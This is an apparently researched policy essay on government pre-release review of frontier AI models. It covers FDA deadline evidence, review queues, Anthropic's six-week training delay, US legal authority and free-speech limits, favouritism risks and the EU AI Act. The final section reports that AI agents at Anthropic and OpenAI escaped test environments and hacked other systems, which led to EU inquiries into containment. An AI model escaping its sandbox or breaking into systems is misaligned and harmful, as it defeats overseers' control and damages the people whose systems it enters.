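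Carpenter and Ting examine this effect with a game between a firm and a regulator. The firm knows more about its product than the regulator, and the regulator has a higher standard than the firm. The firm can run costly experiments whose results are public, submit the product, or give up. The regulator can discourage firms from submitting the worst products, but often can't screen out those just below its standard.

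The game also predicts which firms benefit from the regulator's mistakes. After short testing, the regulator is more suspicious of small firms, because experiments are more expensive for them and they have more reason to skip them. It therefore rejects more good products from small firms and approves more bad ones from large firms. After long testing, the pattern reverses. Carpenter and Ting found consistent support for their predictions about false approvals in 25 years of FDA decisions, but they did not test their predictions about false holds. If the pattern applies to AI, where testing is short, a rushed review would be too easy on the largest developers and too hard on start-ups. But the game assumes that the regulator sees all test results, and AI developers often keep theirs private.

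### What happened when the FDA got deadlines

Since 1992 the FDA has had target dates for its decisions under a deal with Congress, drug companies and patient groups. The deal also gave the agency fees to hire more staff. The targets are now six months for the most important drugs and ten months for most others. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

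The faster reviews may have made decisions worse. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found that approvals clustered just before the deadlines, and that drugs approved then had more safety problems later. They suspect that officials under time pressure neglected the last stages of review, such as deciding what warnings a drug should have.

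In an earlier version of this research, 15 per cent of the 88 drugs that the FDA approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 later received the agency's most severe warning or left the market, compared with 5 per cent of 226 other drugs (Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds*). Those percentages represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few errors in the data could affect the comparison. Carpenter had already corrected some errors that the FDA pointed out, but maintained that the agency's own records also contained errors (KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*).

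In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli object that the 2012 study also contains clear errors and omits obvious alternative explanations. For example, reviewers might take until the deadline to decide on a drug with confusing trial results, and that drug might also cause more problems later, even if the deadline did no harm. So it is fairly clear that deadlines change when officials decide, but less clear that they make the decisions worse. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that deadlines may do more good than harm overall.

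In Carpenter and Grimmer's model, a reward for meeting a deadline shortens the average review but can make the length of any particular review harder to predict. A legislator who wants predictable launch dates may therefore get faster decisions that are no more predictable. The error rate can also rise much faster than the reward.

The comparison with medicines supports having a deadline and watching for rushed approvals near it, but not copying the FDA's six or ten months. An AI model may be outdated by then, whereas a rival can't usually replace a drug within weeks. Harm from a drug also tends to build up patient by patient, which gives officials time to notice it, while a model that can break into computers may do much of its damage in a few days.

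### How many models would be under review at once

The average number of models under review equals the number arriving per day times the number of days each review takes. Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks in the autumn of 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). At that rate, if the government held each model for 30 days, about 2.4 of the company's models would be under review on average (4 ÷ 49 × 30). If it held each for 90 days, the average would be about 7.3.

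Three testing teams, each spending 30 days on one model at a time, could handle the average number of launches, but models would still have to wait because launches bunch together. If models arrived at random times at that average rate, the average wait before a review began would be about 19 days with three teams and about three days with four, according to standard queueing formulas. The fourth team would be idle for part of the year, so a legislature looking for savings might cut it, and a 30-day review would then take about seven weeks on average, including the wait.

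The CAC accepted 120 new service filings in May and June 2026, or about two a day. Beijing officials reported that filings in their city took two months on average. At that rate, about 120 applications would have been in progress at once, or about 300 if each took five months. The true number is probably higher, because these figures leave out applicants who failed or gave up. China can handle so many because companies test their own models and provincial offices share the paperwork. If government testers had to spend 30 days on each filing, they would have about 59 under review at a time, whereas CAISI completes only a few assessments a month.

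### Ways to shorten the wait

A fixed deadline needs a default for reviews that aren't finished in time. Approving an unreviewed model has an expected loss of p·L, and refusing it has an expected loss of (1 − p)·W. With the invented numbers above, approval has the smaller expected loss when p is below about 4.8 per cent, and refusal does when p is higher.

The default also affects how officials and developers behave. If a model is approved when officials miss the deadline, they have a strong reason to finish, but a developer may gain by answering their questions slowly, so the clock should stop while officials wait for an answer. If the model is refused instead, an understaffed office can block it without anyone having to defend the decision, and false holds already attract too little blame.

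A sensible compromise would be to approve hosted models by default, because the developer can still switch them off, and to refuse by default open-weight models and any model that did alarmingly well in the screening test. In either case, officials could extend the review once if they gave written reasons.

Staged release reduces the cost of waiting by giving the model to trusted users first. The American review order of June 2026 follows this approach. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, note that rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities may also receive covered models. If such users account for half the value of early access, the daily cost of delay in the invented example falls to $1 million, and a 90-day review breaks even at 2.3 per cent instead of 4.1. These users can also repair their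 systems during the review, which reduces the loss if the model later proves dangerous. But each new partner could misuse or leak the model, as officials feared with Mythos.

Light review of small updates mainly helps the testers. If two of Google DeepMind's four models had been minor updates that needed five days of review each, the average number under review at any one time would have fallen from 2.4 to 1.4. Lighter review would also give developers a reason to describe big changes as small ones, which is another argument for comparing each update with the last reviewed version.

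Review can also start during training. Under the scheme in *Certified Safe*, the developer submits a timeline and estimates of the model's future capabilities before training, and settles the requirements and experiments with the regulator while training runs. Testing can then start as soon as training ends. If a review needs 90 days of work and 60 of them fit into the training period, the developer and the public wait only 30 days afterward. But the testers still do 90 days of work per model, so the government needs just as many teams. Some work may also be wasted, because new abilities can appear suddenly during training, as *Certified Safe* warns.

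Starting the review early also lets the regulator require good security before the weights exist. If the review begins after training, the weights may already have been stolen.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment (how well it follows human intentions and values). Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the decision (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

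Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes this as a delay to the model's release, but ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) clearly states that it applies to pre-training. The confusion probably arose because Amodei's essay also mentions two other pauses. Anthropic had held back the general release of some new models because its filters against misuse weren't good enough, and it had limited its own staff's use of another model while it strengthened monitoring.

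The six weeks are for building better protection, whereas a government review mostly checks protection that already exists. In the formula, the delay should lower p, the chance that the model is dangerous, instead of raising s. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others. Their work on safeguards may well do more good in six weeks than waiting for officials would.

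Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic has waited longer before. Amodei said at a Council on Foreign Relations event that it held back its first Claude model for roughly six months. But a day's delay now holds back more progress, since METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. By that measure, a six-week delay in late 2026 holds back about as much progress as a twelve-week delay in late 2025. A legislator who writes a number of days into a statute should expect the amount of progress it holds back to change as the pace of improvement changes.

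Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. This is weak evidence that investors don't mind delays, because the company had been listed for less than two weeks and rumours of a codebreaking breakthrough had spread over the weekend.

Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would extend the delay if safety and security had not improved enough by January. For legislation, he prefers blocking the training or release of new models until their safeguards are good enough, because this rewards companies that make progress on safety. A hold that depends on safeguards fits the purpose better than one lasting a fixed number of days, provided the developer knows what would end it.

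## Who may refuse a release and who checks them

A government needs legal authority to delay a developer's model, which Anthropic did not need when it delayed its own training. A refusal without a statute behind it isn't binding, and a court might have ruled that way against India's ministry if a company had sued. The agency also needs to state its standard and give written reasons, so that the developer knows what to fix and a judge can tell whether the refusal was fair. Court review can help the agency too, because winning one case makes its next refusal much easier to enforce.

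### What a President can do without Congress

President Trump's review order of June 2026 disclaims any power to license models. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that he could not lawfully have claimed that power, because the order cites no statute that grants it.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) found no US statute that lets an agency restrict the release of general-purpose AI models. The FDA can regulate AI in medical devices, and NIST can write standards for AI but can't enforce them. The Defense Production Act, which Biden used to require reports from AI developers, lets the President prioritize government orders, stop people hoarding scarce materials and demand information. Those powers exist to secure supplies, which is nearly the opposite of keeping a model off the market.

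The President has more power over dealings with foreigners, mainly through two statutes. One of them, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), is broad but exempts "informational materials". Trump's first administration tried to use it to ban the Chinese-owned video app TikTok, but courts blocked the ban because of that exemption (Del Terzo, 2026, *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*). Congress then passed a law specific to TikTok in 2024, which the Supreme Court upheld. A chatbot's answers look at least as much like informational materials as TikTok's videos do.

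The other statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Commerce used against Anthropic. It has no such exemption, though Harvard Law Review notes that its regulations exclude software that is already widely published. Commerce would therefore find it hardest to restrict a model whose weights anyone can download.

### How export orders escape ordinary review

Most federal agencies must follow the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires them to invite comments before making a rule and lets courts set aside "arbitrary" decisions. *Judicial Review of Pretextual National Security Rationales* (2026) explains that courts expect agencies to give reasons, not just assertions. But the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* exempts export control from both the comment procedure and this kind of court review.

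A company can still ask for "ultra vires" review, in which the court considers only whether the agency has plainly exceeded its powers. *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022) shows how hard these challenges are to win. Commerce had put a spinning mill in Xinjiang on a trade blacklist over forced labour. The company argued that the 2018 Act allowed listing for dangers such as weapons and terrorism, but not for human rights abuses. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, said a challenger must show that the agency breached a "clear and mandatory" limit. It found no breach, partly because the Act also allows "any other action" needed to carry it out. The judges gave the government extra deference because the case concerned foreign policy.

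The best argument against the June order is that Commerce's own regulations define what counts as "releasing" technology, and showing someone a chatbot's answers doesn't seem to fit. The D.C. Circuit weakened that argument by doubting whether an agency that breaks its own regulations can ever be outside its powers in this sense. Commerce could also reply, as Rozenshtein suggests, that some answers might themselves be controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop hacking tools that the regulations already cover. That would be a better justification for filtering dangerous answers than for shutting off a whole model.

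Constitutional claims are more likely to reach a judge. In *Mullins v. Doe*, an immigration case described by the National Law Review, a law barring judicial review blocked only the non-constitutional claims. A court has also suspended the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label on Anthropic, according to EFF, a digital rights group that calls the label unconstitutional retaliation. The Pentagon is a different agency using different powers, so that ruling doesn't settle whether Commerce acted lawfully.

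Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued Commerce on 23 June, argued in a complaint quoted by War on the Rocks that the order "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest". Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports that the company dropped the case once access returned. The court therefore never ruled on whether using a hosted model is an export. An order that lasts 18 days will usually end before a court can rule on it, and Commerce could issue another without a court having upheld the first.

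Donohue (2026) finds that courts have become less willing to defer to the government on national security. This may help future challengers, but only slightly while the 2018 Act bars them from ordinary judicial review.

### Why Congress may have to speak clearly

Under the "major questions doctrine", courts expect an agency to show that Congress clearly authorised it to decide matters of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court used the doctrine in 2022 to strike down a plan that would have moved electricity generation away from coal. Mark and Scher have no doubt that it would apply to licensing AI, an industry that attracted over $100 billion of private investment in 2024.

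The major questions doctrine's effect on export controls is less certain. Ezra (2025) identifies a line of cases in which the Supreme Court read statutes on foreign affairs and national security generously in the President's favour. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Court ruled six to three that IEEPA didn't let the President impose tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote, in a passage quoted by Lawfare, that the President had to identify "clear congressional authorization". But Del Terzo counts only three justices who relied on the major questions doctrine. Three others found the ordinary meaning of the statute sufficient, and the three dissenters would not apply the doctrine to foreign affairs at all.

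Del Terzo then considers what the ruling could mean for export controls. The President has no constitutional power to stop a company selling civilian products abroad, so he depends entirely on the statute. He may have some independent power over military technology as commander in chief. Mythos is hard to classify as civilian or military because the same model can write accounting software and find flaws that an army could exploit.

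A challenger also faces two legal tests that conflict when a statute is unclear. The agency loses under the major questions doctrine but wins under ultra vires review. The statute behind the June order is unclear on whether remote use is an export, so the result could depend on which test the court applied.

A domestic licence is simpler, because Congress would have to create it. Mark and Scher say Congress should also exempt the new regulator from some ordinary procedures. White House reviews of a draft rule and a final rule can take 90 days each, with 30 to 60 days of public comment in between. Approval for a new standard questionnaire to developers takes even longer, because the steps Mark and Scher list add up to 268 days.

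A regulator can't wait that long to update a test of hacking ability. But export control already has a broad exemption from these procedures, and that exemption let the Commerce Department take two models off the market by letter. Congress could instead let the regulator change its tests quickly while keeping full court review of each refusal.

### Whether a model is speech

Even a clear statute has to comply with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Mark and Scher reach a different answer for each part of a model:

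- **Training code** is probably protected, because people write it, read it and teach with it. In the 1990s the government required an export licence for Snuffle, an encryption program by Daniel Bernstein, and a court held that this restricted his speech. The case does not bind courts elsewhere.
- **Weights** are probably not protected. Nobody discusses a trillion numbers one by one, and they work as instructions to a machine.
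- **Outputs** are probably protected as the speech of the person using the model, not of the model itself. Readers also have a right to receive information, whoever or whatever produced it.

EFF, which fought the encryption controls in the 1990s, argues instead that code is speech and that restricting access to AI models raises the same constitutional concerns, because people need such tools to express themselves. It accepts that real cyber risks may justify limited rules, but considers export controls especially easy to abuse.

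Mark and Scher seem right that a file of weights is not speech, but a rule that blocks the weights also blocks the model's outputs, which may be protected. Similarly, a printing press isn't speech, but a government that licensed presses would control what people could print. Mark and Scher themselves advise legislators to assume a high level of protection.

### When a licence becomes a forbidden prior restraint

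American courts almost never allow a prior restraint that bans publication outright. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government failed to stop newspapers from publishing a secret defence study because it could not show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Judges accept licensing more readily, since officials can grant permission as well as refuse it. Mark and Scher conclude that a licence to release a model would probably be lawful if it had four safeguards. The table applies these safeguards to the June order and to the emergency power in the FRONTIER Act.

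| Safeguard | June letter to Anthropic | FRONTIER Act emergency order |
|---|---|---|
| Clear standard | None published | "Imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Prompt decision | No deadline | Decision within 30 days of a request for a hearing |
| Court review | Very narrow | Full review of a final order only |
| Government must justify the refusal | No, the challenger must show a plain excess of power | Yes, at the hearing |

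The legal standard also depends on the type of test. Testing whether a model can break into a simulated network mostly concerns what the model can do. But a rule that it must not explain how to make a biological weapon regulates content, so the government would have to show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a standard known as strict scrutiny. Mark and Scher think it could. In 2010 the Supreme Court let the government ban training for designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that an attack was imminent. A test of political answers like China's would almost certainly fail strict scrutiny.

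Critics argue that the United States already has an unlawful restraint of this kind. According to speechmap's *Algorithmic Prior Restraint*, the Commerce Department reviewed the thresholds at which Fable's new filters refuse a request, with no published standard and no way to challenge the result. But *the once and future fable 5*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls it highly unlikely that courts would put every use of a model beyond government control. Both could be right, because a licence can be constitutional in principle while a privately negotiated one, which lacks all four safeguards, is not.

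### The argument that "voluntary" review is licensing in practice

The Center for American Progress concedes that no single step by the administration created a licensing system, but argues that the steps together did. Its case depends on five premises:

1. Officials ask developers to submit their strongest models and sometimes to delay them.
2. Officials can take a model off the market within hours.
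3. They have done this to a company that refused a request.
4. Other developers know this and act accordingly.
5. A request that a company can't safely refuse is a requirement.

The first two premises are factually true, although no court has approved the power in the second. The third needs qualifying, because Anthropic had refused a recall, not a review. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, reports that the American and British governments had both reviewed Fable before its launch.

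OpenAI's decision to delay GPT-5.6 two weeks after the order supports the fourth premise. The reported terms of the unpublished framework also lend it some support. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) relays an Axios report that a company's own employees would have limited access to a model during its 30-day review. A company would be unlikely to welcome this restriction unless it expected something in return or feared the alternative.

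The administration correctly replies that developers remain legally free to decline a review and launch anyway. This is consistent with the framework's exclusion of open-weight models, whose developers don't have to ask anyone. If a leading developer declined a review, launched anyway and suffered no consequences, that would settle the matter, but no such case is publicly known.

"Licensing" may overstate the protection that review gives developers. A company can normally rely on a licence, but Fable went through review and was offline three days after launch. The Foundation for American Innovation predicted in early June that the review order would work as compulsory approval, but a formal approval would at least give the developer a decision to cite.

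The administration can also defend secrecy on security grounds. A developer that knows the test questions can train its model to pass them, and a detailed list of dangerous abilities might help an attacker. In the letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), even the coalition that asked for publication in September accepts that officials may need to withhold some parts. These are reasons to hide the test questions, but not to keep developers from knowing how long a review takes, who decides or how to appeal.

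### Favouritism, political demands and incumbents

Officials who control access to a model can reward their friends. The June order gives them a say in choosing a model's "trusted partners", a term it doesn't define, and Just Security points out that a model might never be released beyond those partners. It also notes that the law firm A&O Shearman was soon advising companies to approach agencies "proactively" to improve their chances of selection. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical case in which the Republican National Committee gets a new model before an election and the Democratic National Committee does not. Nothing in the published order would prevent this or bring it to light.

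Officials could also demand changes to what a model says. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) describes how this could happen gradually. One administration might ask a developer to prove that its model won't help build a cyberweapon, and a later one might ask why the model disagrees with federal policy. In India, the permission rule followed a chatbot's answer about the Prime Minister, so political motives can be present from the start. Trump has already issued an order against "woke AI".

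The third danger is capture by the largest companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials showed the framework to selected companies and left out most smaller and open-source developers. Smaller firms told Nolan that being outside the framework might hurt them, because customers may prefer models that seem government-approved. Others thought that fewer obligations could help them catch up. It is unclear which effect is larger, but in either case the established firms have commented on rules that most of their smaller rivals haven't read.

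Critics on the left and right share these worries, as the September letter showed, but they would probably disagree on a solution. Loesel, who works at the free-market James Madison Institute, wants to keep CAISI's voluntary testing and add no new powers. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the President a temporary, strictly controlled power to restrict models. Loesel's approach leaves less room for abuse, but it depends on every developer of a dangerous model cooperating.

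### Remedies

The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes most of the remedies below. The last column applies each to the June order.

| Danger | Remedy | Effect in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Favouring some firms | Published criteria for restricting a model and choosing partners | Anthropic could have compared Amazon's finding with the criteria |
| Political demands | Written reasons and a fast appeal | A judge could have rejected reasons unrelated to safety |
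| Advantage to incumbents | The same procedure, open to every developer | Start-ups could have read the terms |
| An order kept as a bargaining chip | Expiry after 30 days unless officials produce new evidence | None, because the order ended after 18 days |
| Secret orders | Report to congressional committees within 48 hours | Congress would have had the evidence by 14 June |

The expiry date would limit a long restriction, but it would not have shortened this one. A fast appeal would have helped more, because Anthropic could have asked someone outside the dispute to decide whether Amazon's finding justified a shutdown, and might not have had to negotiate an end to the restriction.

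The Atlantic Council also proposes separating testing from enforcement. CAISI would examine the model, and Commerce's export bureau could restrict it only after a written finding from CAISI. This would make it harder for an official with a grudge to act alone, although both bodies belong to the same department. The Council also warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if it could be used to punish them. A rule could reduce this problem by making the most important disclosures compulsory.

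### The European alternative

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, but the European Union does not require official approval before a model is released. The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*.

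The imaginary Larkfield would come under the Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models. They normally apply above 10^25 operations, and Heron took 7.2 × 10^25 to train. The procedure would go roughly like this:

1. Larkfield notifies the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test Heron, manage serious risks and report serious incidents.
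2. It launches on 1 October without waiting for an answer.
3. If the Commission suspects a breach or a serious risk, it can demand documents and then evaluate Heron itself.
4. It can ask Larkfield to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. If Larkfield doesn't comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

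With a turnover of €2 billion, Larkfield would risk a fine of €60 million. For developers with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum fine is €15 million, so a small developer could lose a much larger share of its turnover than a big one.

The European arrangement has a statute, a public threshold and court review, all of which the American one lacks. A slow official can't hold up a launch, and a company has less reason to seek favours beforehand. The drawback is that the Commission may learn of a danger only after Europeans have started using the model. That may be tolerable for a hosted chatbot, but much less so for a model with open weights.

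The Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report published on 4 December. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web wrote in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) that by mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

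Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't apply, because it exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. But the exemption excludes testing in "real world conditions", and an agent that breaks into a real company's computers is acting in the real world. The companies can answer that those words refer to planned trials, and that they meant to keep their agents inside a simulation. They would find it harder to claim the exemption for any model that was already on sale when they tested it.

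If the lawyers are right, the Commission could order Larkfield to withdraw a finished chatbot but could do nothing under the Act about a more dangerous version that escaped from a test the month before launch. If they are wrong, European officials will have some control over experiments inside AI companies, though none over release dates.
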